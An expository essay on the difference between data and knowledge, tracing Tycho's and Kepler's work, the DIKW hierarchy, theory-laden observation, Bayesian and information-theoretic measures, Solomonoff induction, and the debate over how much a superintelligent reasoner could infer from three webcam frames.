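# Data and knowledge as inputs to intelligence

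## What is the difference between data and knowledge?

An intelligent system, such as a person, an animal, a research community or a computer program, works from two inputs, data and knowledge. Data are records of how the world was. They come from sensing or measurement, and reasoning alone cannot supply them. Knowledge consists of the theories, models and digested information that a reasoner builds from data and can apply to new cases. Everyday speech rarely separates the two, because the same books and databases contain both and most people get most of both second-hand. The difference matters when something is missing, because it determines whether the system needs more observation or more reasoning.

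### Tycho's tables and Kepler's laws

Planetary astronomy around 1600 is an unusually clear example of the difference, since one man gathered the data and another made the knowledge. Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman, spent twenty years on the island of Hven measuring the positions of stars and planets without a telescope. *Astrometry during the past 2000 years* (2011) puts the Danish king's support for the work at one or two percent of the king's annual income. This funding helped Tycho measure positions to within about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, which *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) rates as twenty times better than earlier astronomers had managed. An entry for Mars in his records, which gives a time and a place in the sky, is data.

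Johannes Kepler, a German mathematician who had become Tycho's assistant in Prague, worked on the Mars entries from Tycho's death in 1601 until 1605. He derived two laws from them. The first is that Mars travels around the Sun on an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus, and the second is that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These laws are knowledge because they also cover nights when nobody observed Mars, and they hold for Neptune, which had not yet been discovered. *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, estimates that astronomical predictions typically erred by several degrees before Kepler and that his work made them nearly 100 times more accurate.

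Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes on the book in which Kepler published the result, reconstructs his long route from the tables to the laws. Kepler began with the traditional shape, a circle with the Sun off centre, and took 70 attempts to fit it by trial and error to four positions of Mars. He then checked it against eight more positions and found an average error of about 50 arcseconds, within Tycho's margin of error. But the same circle put Mars at the wrong distances from the Sun, and when Kepler shifted its centre to correct the distances, the directions were wrong by as much as eight arcminutes. An astronomer used to the older standard of ten arcminutes would have accepted that error, but Kepler trusted Tycho's measurements and gave up the circle. In the translation given by Case Western Reserve University's *Kepler Applies the Scientific Method*,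 he wrote, "Those eight minutes pointed the road to a complete reformation in astronomy."

Before Tycho, the shape of Mars's orbit was a data-limited question, meaning that better reasoning would have helped little without better observations. The ellipse is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, and a mathematician with records accurate only to ten arcminutes would have had little hope of detecting the difference. By 1601 the question had become knowledge-limited, because Tycho's observations already supported a better theory than anyone had.

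Data can also be too precise for existing theory to explain. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) relays the argument that Kepler was lucky, because measurements precise enough to show the pull of the other planets on Mars would have misled him. The argument is speculative but reasonable, since nobody yet had the theory of gravity needed to explain the small departures from an ellipse that this pull causes.

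### The sealed room

A rough test for telling data from knowledge is to ask whether a reasoner sealed in a windowless room with unlimited time could have produced the item.

A reasoner can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, as Euclid did, without observing the world, but it can't work out the position of the star Aldebaran this way because logic and mathematics don't determine it. The same is true of today's temperature in Lima. With old climate records, a reasoner could give a range of about fifteen degrees and rarely be wrong, but somebody has to read a thermometer in Lima to get the exact figure.

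A drug's side effects are harder to classify. A reasoner with complete physics and a complete description of the human body could in principle compute them. Nobody has that description, and getting it would take an enormous amount of measurement, because human enzymes and receptors are the outcome of one particular evolutionary history and vary from person to person. So the patient records from a drug trial are data, and the leaflet's statement that one patient in ten gets a headache is knowledge derived from them.

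One way to define data is as information a reasoner must get from outside because it cannot derive it from what it already has. What counts as data therefore depends on what the reasoner starts with. A reasoner with no observations could describe an ellipse, but would have no grounds for choosing it over any other curve as the shape of a planet's orbit. Given Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, it could work out Kepler's laws, roughly as Kepler did. Given the laws but no tables, it still could not say where Mars is tonight, because it would need at least a few sightings to fix the size, tilt and timing of the orbit.

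Philosophers have long disputed how much reason can establish without data. Rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz held that reason, working from innate ideas or self-evident principles, can establish substantial truths about the world. Descartes derived laws of motion from the constancy of God, including the rule that a small body can never set a larger resting one in motion, however fast it strikes. A simple experiment with two balls of different sizes refutes this rule. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume held that the content of thought comes from experience, and that reason without it reveals only relations among ideas, as in mathematics. Francis Bacon had already urged scientists to build their theories from "experiences", meaning both observations and experimental results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Kant later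 tried to reconcile the two views by arguing that experience supplies the material and the mind supplies the framework that orders it. There was less disagreement about particular facts, such as the temperature in Lima. Leibniz thought that God could deduce even those, but he did not expect people to.

### The data-to-wisdom hierarchy

Information science has a more popular scheme. In a 1988 address, published the next year, the management theorist Russell Ackoff ranked the contents of the mind from data at the bottom, through information, knowledge and understanding, to wisdom at the top. Bernstein, in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis*, notes that later versions left out understanding. The remaining four levels are usually drawn as a pyramid and called DIKW, after their initials.

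The encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) sets out Ackoff's definitions. Data are symbols, produced by observation, that represent properties of objects and events. Information is data processed to answer questions beginning with "who", "what", "where", "when" or "how many". Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions. Wisdom is judgement about what is worth doing. For example, a weather station's log is data, the average July temperature is information, and knowing how to use that average to run a heating system is knowledge. Ackoff also gave proportions for the average mind, which he appears to have invented: forty percent data, thirty percent information, twenty percent knowledge, ten percent understanding and virtually no wisdom.

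*The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) examined widely read textbooks and described the hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom as one of the field's taken-for-granted models. Researchers agree much less on what the words mean. A 2007 survey of 45 researchers, cited in ISKO's entry, collected 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge.

The main problem is treating knowledge as what remains after enough filtering of data. Frické, in *The knowledge pyramid*, judges the hierarchy unsound and traces it to inductivism, the view that theories follow from accumulated observations. But the fact that rattlesnakes A, B and C are dangerous does not imply that all rattlesnakes are, and observing more dangerous ones does not change this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary philosophy of science* credits the point to Hume. Theories also involve things like electrons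 and genes, which are not directly observed.

An early dispute over the difference between data and knowledge concerned Kepler. John Stuart Mill thought Kepler had merely described the facts in Tycho's records. *My gloss on Peirce on Kepler* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's objection that Mill seemed to think Tycho's observations had given Kepler the places of Mars in space. They had given him only directions as seen from a moving Earth. Peirce's argument is stronger, because to get from directions to an orbit, Kepler needed a theory of the Earth's motion and a guess at the shape of Mars's path, and then he had to find out how badly the guess failed.

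Some critics go further and reverse the pyramid. In *Data Is More Than Knowledge*, Tuomi (1999) argues that data emerge only once there is information, and information only once there is knowledge. Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe lends this view some support. The man left his notebooks to the Royal Society, where they were useless because no question had guided the collecting. But a strict reversal cannot explain where the first knowledge came from. ISKO's entry concludes that knowledge shapes what people record and that the records, in turn, reshape what they know.

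### How theory gets into data

If knowledge shapes the records, the line between data and knowledge is less sharp than the sealed room suggests. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Hanson asked whether Tycho, who believed that the Earth stood still, and Kepler, who believed that the Sun did, would see the same thing if they watched the dawn together. He concluded, as quoted in *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis (TDOT)*, that "observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x." Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, took up the idea and cited an experiment with trick playing cards. People who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one, and needed repeated exposures before they noticed anything wrong.

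Interpreting instrument readings also requires prior knowledge. A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column, and converting that height to a temperature requires calibration against known reference points and the assumption that mercury expands regularly between them. Tycho Brahe's sightings needed correcting because the atmosphere bends starlight. Kepler suspected that Tycho had made this correction badly, and did his own research in optics while studying the orbit of Mars.

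If theory enters every observation, testing a theory by observation could be circular, so perhaps no observation can overturn a theory. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, gives the standard reply that the theory behind an observation need not be the theory under test. For example, correcting for the bending of light in air does not require assuming that orbits are round. Brewer and Lambert reviewed psychological experiments on perception and cases from the history of science, and found that theory strongly affects what people see only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or the perceptual judgement is difficult.

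A dispute over radioactivity fits that finding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes from particle strikes and reported them from elements for which Ernest Rutherford's laboratory had seen none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and secretly switched between the normal setup and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, which showed that their expectations had affected the data.

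Good records can also remain useful after the theory of the person who made them is rejected. Joseph Priestley measured changes in water level and took them to show how much phlogiston, a supposed fire-substance, a gas contained. Antoine Lavoisier reported the same levels after he had abandoned phlogiston in favor of oxygen. Similarly, Tycho believed that the Earth was fixed, but Kepler used his tables to argue that it moves. This seems to be the best reason to distinguish data from knowledge, even though no datum is free of theory.

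Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, add a stage between data and theory, which they illustrate with the melting point of lead. The data are repeated readings from one thermometer on one sample, which differ slightly. The melting point, about 327.5 °C, is a phenomenon, their term for a stable feature of the world that investigators infer from the data, usually by averaging, under assumptions about how errors behave. It need not equal any single reading. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but not why one particular reading was slightly high, since that depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed the lead start to melt. Kepler made a similar inference when he tested his circle against twelve positions. He calculated each position from a group of sightings around the right date,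 rather than copying it from Tycho's books. Because a phenomenon is inferred from data, it belongs with knowledge, though it remains very close to the data.

### Mixed cases

Some items must be split into parts before the sealed-room test can be applied. A chemistry textbook is mostly knowledge, but its table of melting points summarizes many measurements, so a student who brings the book into the room also brings the benefit of those measurements. An inherited instinct works as knowledge too, but no record survives of the encounters with the world that produced it. A young cuckoo finds its way to Africa without having met its parents or observed anything about the route. Over many generations, cuckoos that flew the wrong way left fewer descendants, and this selection shaped the instinct.

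The output of a simulation often looks exactly like data. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich, whose classification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, calls it synthetic data, as opposed to real data, which come from physical interaction with the thing under study. A reasoner cut off from the world could generate all of it by running the program, so it counts as a consequence of knowledge, though this leaves open whether it can also be new knowledge. Researchers can still use it, for instance, to test analysis software on inputs whose true answer they already know. Data assimilation, by contrast, combines data with knowledge by weighting measurements and a model's estimates according to the uncertainty of each.

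A large body of human text contains copied measurements, theories, fiction and mistakes. It is also data about what people write. ISKO's entry counts as data both that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street and that there are four primes between 10 and 20. By the sealed-room test, the fact about primes is not a datum, since anyone can work it out, and the address is a datum about Conan Doyle's stories rather than about London. A program that learns only from such text gets first-hand data on human writing, but everything else it learns is second-hand.

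### Hypotheses, priors and bits

Probability theory gives a way to measure what an observation contributes. A hypothesis is one candidate account of how the data came about. A prior is the weight that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data in question. Bayes' rule states how the weight should change:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, P(D | H) is the probability of the data D if H is true, P(D) is the probability of the data across all the hypotheses, and P(H | D) is the new weight of H.

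How much data it takes to persuade someone depends on their prior, the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose an astronomer uses Tycho's instruments to check one position of Mars, to help decide whether its orbit is a circle or an ellipse. In this made-up example, the best circle misses the position badly 90 percent of the time if the orbit is an ellipse and 10 percent of the time if it is a circle. If the check shows a miss, an astronomer who started at even odds should now give the ellipse 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 90 percent. One who was taught that orbits are circles and gave the ellipse 1 percent should move to only about 8 percent. A second, independent miss should raise that to 45 percent, and a third to 88 percent.

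A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The astronomer who considers both shapes equally likely therefore starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.47 when the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. Either result of the check leaves the astronomer at 90 to 10, so the check removes 0.53 bits on average. This is the mutual information between the reading and the shape of the orbit, which is the average number of bits of information that learning one gives about the other.

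If the astronomer had a cruder instrument, with which a miss turned up 55 percent of the time for an ellipse and 45 percent for a circle, the mutual information would fall to 0.007 bits. The astronomer would need at least 74 independent readings from it to get as much information as one reading from the better instrument that the king's money bought.

Bayes' rule only reweights hypotheses that the reasoner has already listed, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Most astronomers before Kepler had not considered the ellipse even as an unlikely hypothesis, so Bayes' rule could not have led them to it. Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, similarly reject the equation of theory with a prior. They argue that a theory works at a higher level, by constraining which models are admissible at all.

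To get the laws from the tables and the list of hypotheses, Kepler also needed computation, the processing that turns data and existing knowledge into conclusions. Computation adds no observations of the world. Kepler spent four years doing the arithmetic by hand, to six digits. The reasoner in the sealed room has unlimited computation, and theorists disagree about whether that is a fair idealisation of intelligence. The definition in *A General Theory of Intelligence* requires an intelligent system to be able to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources. That paper disputes the 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and regard any mention of limited resources as superfluous or wrong.

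We can assume unlimited computation when distinguishing data from knowledge, because computation alone cannot reveal the temperature in Lima. But this assumption hides much of the reason for having knowledge. A reasoner with Tycho Brahe's tables and unlimited computation could predict Mars's position from scratch every time someone asked. When computation is limited, it is better to remember that the orbit is an ellipse than to work it out again each time.

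## How much could a perfect reasoner learn from very little data?

The minimum data any reasoner needs can be calculated in bits. Identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits, because a yes-or-no test removes on average at most half of the remaining probability. Identifying one of a million hypotheses therefore takes about 20 tests, provided the tests are never wrong.

A single test can do better by luck. Someone who asks whether the answer is hypothesis number 417,203 and hears "yes" has finished in one step. But that happens one time in a million, so the question yields only about 0.00002 bits on average, while a question that splits the list in half always yields a full bit.

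A reasoner needs more tests when the tests are unreliable. If each test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, like the astronomer's check on Mars, it yields at most 0.53 bits, so finding the right one of a million hypotheses takes at least about 38 tests. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the Bayesian way to get close to this minimum when the hypotheses can be put in order. The reasoner starts with equal weights and asks the question that splits the total weight in half. At 90 percent reliability, it then multiplies the weights on the side the answer favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2, and repeats.

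Being confident of the result takes more tests. Finding the right hypothesis 95 percent of the time takes about 52 on average, by a formula that Gretta and Price credit to Burnashev and Zigangirov. A clumsier reasoner could ask each of the 20 questions seven times and go with the majority, which is about as reliable but takes 140 tests. Good reasoning saves almost two thirds of the data, but even perfect reasoning would not make ten tests enough.

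These figures apply only if the errors are independent. Thirty-eight readings from one faulty instrument share its fault, so they may be little more informative than a single reading.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Outside such puzzles, hypotheses are not equally likely and nobody supplies a list of them. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that provides both a list and prior weights. The list contains every computer program that could generate the observations. A program L bits long gets a prior weight of about 2^−L, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The reasoner updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts the next observation with a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

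Solomonoff also proved a limit on how badly this method can do. For a sequence of zeros and ones, Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives it as:

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Here μₜ is the true probability that digit t is a one, given the digits before it, and ξₜ is the ideal predictor's estimate of that probability. E is the average over the sequences the environment might produce. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The bound holds up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

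Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, the expected total squared error for an environment with a 1,000-bit description is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. On average, the predictor will be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 digits, and by 0.5 or more on fewer than 1,400.

In the proof, the true program starts with a weight of about 2^−1000. Whenever the average predicts worse than the true program, the true program tends to gain weight at the expense of the others. Its weight can't exceed 1, so there is room for only about 1,000 doublings. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that the predictor doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis to predict well. Several programs may agree about the next digit while disagreeing about everything else.

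No physical system can run this predictor. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no finite computation gives the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. To compute the weights exactly, a machine would have to know whether each program will ever print the digits seen so far. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. The machine can improve its estimate by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how far off the estimate still is. Even if it ignored all programs longer than 1,000 bits, it would have around 10^301 to try.

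Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average loss, measured in bits, exceeds the ideal by at most a small amount η. The extra squared error is also of order η when averaged over environments drawn from the prior, but in a particular environment it can be of order η × 2^K, where K is the length of that environment's shortest description. For η = 0.001 and K = 30, η × 2^K is about a million.

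Their bad case is a predictor that matches the ideal one except after some rare opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a long time. This barely raises its average error, because the sequence almost never occurs. But in an environment that does open that way, the predictor will fail over and over. A reasoner in our universe faces one particular environment, which may well be a rare one.

### How much evidence did Einstein have?

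Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, has argued that people fall very far short of a perfect reasoner. One of his examples is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as a curvature of space and time. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test the theory during a solar eclipse. When asked what he would do if the observations disagreed with it, Einstein reportedly replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

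Yudkowsky (2007), in *Einstein's Arrogance*, defends this answer by counting bits. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that a wrong theory passes only one time in a million supplies about 20 bits, leaving about 100 candidates. Yudkowsky argues that a theorist needs most of the evidence just to single out the right theory for attention, although people usually think of evidence as justifying a theory somebody has already thought of. On his account, Einstein needed that much evidence to find the right equations, and it would have been a strange coincidence if he had just enough to find them but too little to be confident in them.

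*Einstein's Speed*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, describes some of what narrowed the search. A body's resistance to being pushed always matches the strength with which gravity pulls on it, which suggests that gravity is a kind of inertia. The new theory also had to obey special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space, time and the speed of light, and to conserve energy and momentum. Physicists had already worked out these constraints from a great many measurements, so Einstein had much more evidence than the few numbers he checked at the end.

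The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the 2007 essay that most theorists who are sure they are right turn out to be wrong, and that Einstein may have been lucky. If 100 theorists have each narrowed the field to the same 100 candidates and each backs a different one, one of them will be right without having any more evidence than the rest, and that is the theorist whose confidence people will remember. Evidence and luck together had to supply about 27 bits, but we can't tell from the bit count how much came from each. Einstein's earlier success with special relativity makes pure luck less likely.

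### The alien message

The more famous claim comes from a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth, at one bit per second. After a month and a half they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which form a grid. After ten years of work, physicists and cryptographers have two leading theories. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by fixed local rules.

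The first 128 bits of a second grid settle the matter in favour of the five dimensions. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little. The humans eventually work out the aliens' psychology and biochemistry, and take control of their world before the aliens notice that anyone intelligent is there.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner far beyond any human that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by its third webcam frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". It might even guess the theory from one frame that showed how a blade of grass bends. Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer, but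 he puts that limit at what Solomonoff's method would extract and thinks people wrongly assume it is near human performance.

The story explains the idea well but isn't evidence for it, since its author decided which theories would work. Although the people in it have little data about the aliens, they also already know plenty of mathematics, physics and evolutionary biology. They test their theories properly, by fitting them to the first 32 rows of a grid and predicting the other 224.

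### What three frames contain

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply, considering the frames one at a time and assuming that the reasoner had somehow worked out how to read the image files.

The reasoner gains an enormous amount from the first frame, which rules out every world that could not have produced it. In the second, the apple has turned slightly. Marks near its middle have moved further than marks near its edge, some have disappeared on one side and new ones have appeared on the other, and nothing else in the picture has behaved this way. The reasoner might guess that it is seeing a solid object in three dimensions. Two frames give a speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing. The gains then shrink quickly. More frames make constant acceleration more certain, but the 21st adds very little to the first 20.

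Observing constant downward acceleration is far from enough to establish Newton's law of gravity, by which any two masses attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Two apples in the frame would, if anything, count against the law, since they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, Newton's law gives an attraction of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The distance in titotal's post is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation leaves out a division by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg,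 a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

Several simpler accounts fit the three frames just as well. Most of the accounts in this table come from titotal's post:

| Account of the fall | What it needs besides the apple | What could tell it apart from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Things naturally accelerate downwards | Nothing | Measurements at very different heights |
| The camera is on an accelerating spaceship | A spaceship | A view outside |
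| The ground pulls on some hidden property, like charge | The hidden property | Falls of many different materials |
| Masses attract by Newton's law | An unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than the apple | Cavendish's balance, or the Moon's orbit |
| General relativity | The same unseen body, and curved spacetime | Mercury's orbit, or starlight passing near the Sun |

A preference for simplicity counts against the last two rows, since a reasoner that has seen only an apple has no other reason to suppose there is a planet below the picture. The frames also don't favour an inverse-square law over other laws of attraction, because gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height, far too little for a webcam to detect.

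Telling relativity from Newton's law is far harder. In a video shot at 30 frames a second, the distance the apple falls between frames grows by about 11 millimetres from the first pair of frames to the next. Relativity's correction to gravity at the Earth's surface is about seven parts in ten billion, which changes those 11 millimetres by less than a tenth of the width of an atom. If the camera could measure the growth to within a millimetre, one fall would supply around 10^−17 bits about which theory is right. At one fall per second, collecting a single bit would take about three billion years. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the exact strength of gravity that each theory predicts for that spot. Without that knowledge, the reasoner couldn't tell the correction from a slight difference in the strength of gravity.

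A blade of grass doesn't help much. Its shape depends on its density, its mass and the stiffness of its cells, none of which the reasoner knows. titotal also reveals that both of the post's sample pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity. A reasoner that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

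### Short laws and large pictures

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim replied that this treats the superintelligence like a physics student with a ruler, whereas an ideal reasoner would use every pixel. A few pictures contain megabytes of data, while one defender guessed that the known laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte of code.

If everything needed to predict the pictures fitted into a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, Solomonoff's bound would limit the ideal predictor's total squared error to about 2,800. One uncompressed colour frame of a million pixels has 24 million bits, so the predictor would have done most of its learning early in the first frame.

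But the bound concerns the prediction of pixels. A predictor can get the pixels right by giving most of its weight to programs that model smooth surfaces, shadows and constant acceleration, and none of these programs needs to include curved spacetime. Most of the 24 million bits describe this particular apple and the camera's noise. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room provides hardly more information than a toy camera would. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the pictures and the laws in dispute, which is close to zero for the fall itself.

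The defenders also said that falling is only a small part of what the pictures show. Colours, shadows and the bending of light in water drops on the apple's skin all depend on electromagnetism, and the theory of electromagnetism led Einstein to special relativity. This seems to me the best of the replies, because it doesn't rely on measuring gravity. But a webcam records far less than a spectrum. For each pixel, it records only three totals, for light that has passed through a red, a green and a blue filter, and the reasoner doesn't know what the filters are. titotal adds that even a spectrum would be hard to use, because the theory of how hot bodies glow involves temperature, which the reasoner has never come across.

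A program that gets from the laws of physics to a picture of an apple must also specify the camera, the lighting, the planet, the apple and where in the universe all this is happening, which adds to its length. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the general point that a theory of the universe predicts nothing for an observer until it includes the observer's location. The right quantity to minimise is therefore the combined length of the theory and the description that locates the observer.

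His extreme example is the string 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, which lists the counting numbers in binary. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself. The apple involves a milder version of the same trade-off. An ideal reasoner compares programs by the length of the whole description, so it might prefer more complicated laws if getting from them to the pixels takes fewer bits.

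One defender answered that a megabyte might cover the camera, the planet and the rest, which would still fit within a few pictures. Nobody has worked out the actual figure. The missing information also includes numbers that physicists can only measure. Hutter notes that the standard model of particle physics, the best current account of matter, has about 20 of them. Recording each to six digits would take only about 400 bits, but three frames of an apple don't contain those bits, and the shortness of the equations doesn't help to find them.

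### Can a reasoner start with no knowledge?

Even if the pictures contained enough information, a reasoner would still have to extract it. *That Alien Message* imagines an extremely intelligent reasoner that has seen only three frames. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that such a reasoner is impossible because intelligence consists largely of knowledge a system has already accumulated.

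The post separates the most that anyone could infer from some data from what a given reasoner can actually reach. The first has a fixed ceiling. Someone who hears that a person has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, can't work out the sex of the third. The second is usually much lower. A list of cities and a map determine the shortest route through all of them, but for a couple of hundred cities, trying every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. (There are cleverer methods than trying every route, though computer scientists don't expect any of them to be fast on all such problems.)

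On this view, a reasoner builds each hypothesis out of earlier ones. A child learns to multiply before learning to raise numbers to powers, and nobody could propose that mass curves spacetime without some notion of mass and curvature. A reasoner can skip steps only if it already has their results, either from earlier learning or from its design. The post counts a helpful design as built-in knowledge, which somebody or something had to acquire.

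Readers raised a good counterexample in AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It started with only the rules of chess and overtook centuries of human theory in a short time by playing a vast number of games against itself. In the terms used so far, this was computation rather than data, because the rules fully determine what happens in a chess game and the program had nothing to observe. AlphaZero shows that a reasoner can get through the steps very fast when it can check each one itself. A reasoner with three frames can calculate what many possible universes would look like, but it cannot check which one it lives in.

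The argument about sequence therefore applies to real reasoners but not to Solomonoff's predictor, which has every hypothesis on its list from the start. The argument's author also doesn't prove how many steps a discovery like gravity requires. But the argument does undermine the idea that a mind could start from nothing and skip straight to modern physics.

### Considering, preferring and acting on a hypothesis

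Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a reasoner has thought of general relativity, that it considers the theory more likely than the alternatives, and that it is justified in acting on the theory.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's sentence makes only the weakest claim, that the reasoner would be considering the theory. For Solomonoff's predictor this is true but trivial, because general relativity is on the list before the first frame of the apple arrives. For a real reasoner the claim could be false, for the reasons in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, or it could be true just because the reasoner likes geometry. As Yudkowsky notes, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

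titotal reads the passage as claiming more, namely that the reasoner would give Newton's gravity a high probability and relativity a decent one. A monkey at a typewriter could type out Newton's equations, the post says, without having deduced them. What counts is whether the reasoner could use what it learned from the frames. On this reading titotal is right. The claim that people use a small part of their evidence may still be true, since it doesn't depend on the apple.

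A reasoner doesn't always need to settle on one theory before it acts. Every account in the table predicts that the apple will keep falling, so a reasoner that can't choose between them can still catch it. The reasoner would need to choose before setting the clocks on a navigation satellite, because Newton's theory and Einstein's predict different rates for those clocks.

A reasoner may even be right to act on a hypothesis it considers unlikely. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient with a 10 percent chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is a loss of 1 and treating a healthy person is a loss of 0.01, then treatment has an expected loss of 0.009 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1, so the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient is probably healthy.

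### Underdetermination

Philosophers say that a body of data underdetermines a theory when incompatible theories fit the data equally well, so that fit alone gives no grounds for preferring one of them.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can't test a hypothesis on its own, only together with assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't reveal which part was wrong. If two apples don't drift together, the reasoner can reject the idea that masses attract each other, or it can suppose that the attraction is too weak to see or is hidden by air currents. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's law, supposed that another planet was affecting the orbit, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but in that case Newton's law was wrong.

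In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. He later argued that two complete theories might conflict but agree on every possible observation. This claim is much stronger than anything the apple example shows. Turning the camera or building a balance would distinguish most of the accounts in the table, so their underdetermination is temporary. The possibility that the whole scene is a simulation may be harder to rule out, since a good enough simulation would produce the same observations.

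Bayes' rule shows how a reasoner can still have a preference. For two hypotheses it gives:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

When both hypotheses make the data equally probable, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose general relativity takes 200 bits more to describe than constant acceleration. Under Solomonoff's prior, it starts out 2^200 times less likely, and it remains so after three frames that both hypotheses predict equally well.

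That prior depends on the programming language. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's claim argued that general relativity may be as short as Newton's law, or shorter, for a reasoner as familiar with curved spaces as with flat ones. This is possible, because a language can have either kind of space built in. If translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis can have up to 2^1000 times the weight in one that it has in the other. Enough relevant data will make up for any such difference, but three frames of an apple are not enough. A reasoner that already knew special relativity would have a good reason to treat curved spacetime as a simple idea, but it could not have learned that reason from the apple.

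## How does knowledge reduce the amount of data needed?

A learner can infer nothing about new cases from old ones unless it assumes some connection between them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from the earlier bowls whether it will be tasty. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not-tasty bowls, and 128 possible methods of prediction. For each method, there is one sequence in which it gets every day right, three in which it gets one day wrong, three in which it gets two days wrong, and one in which it gets every day wrong. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including those that expect the next bowl to be like the earlier ones and those that expect the opposite.

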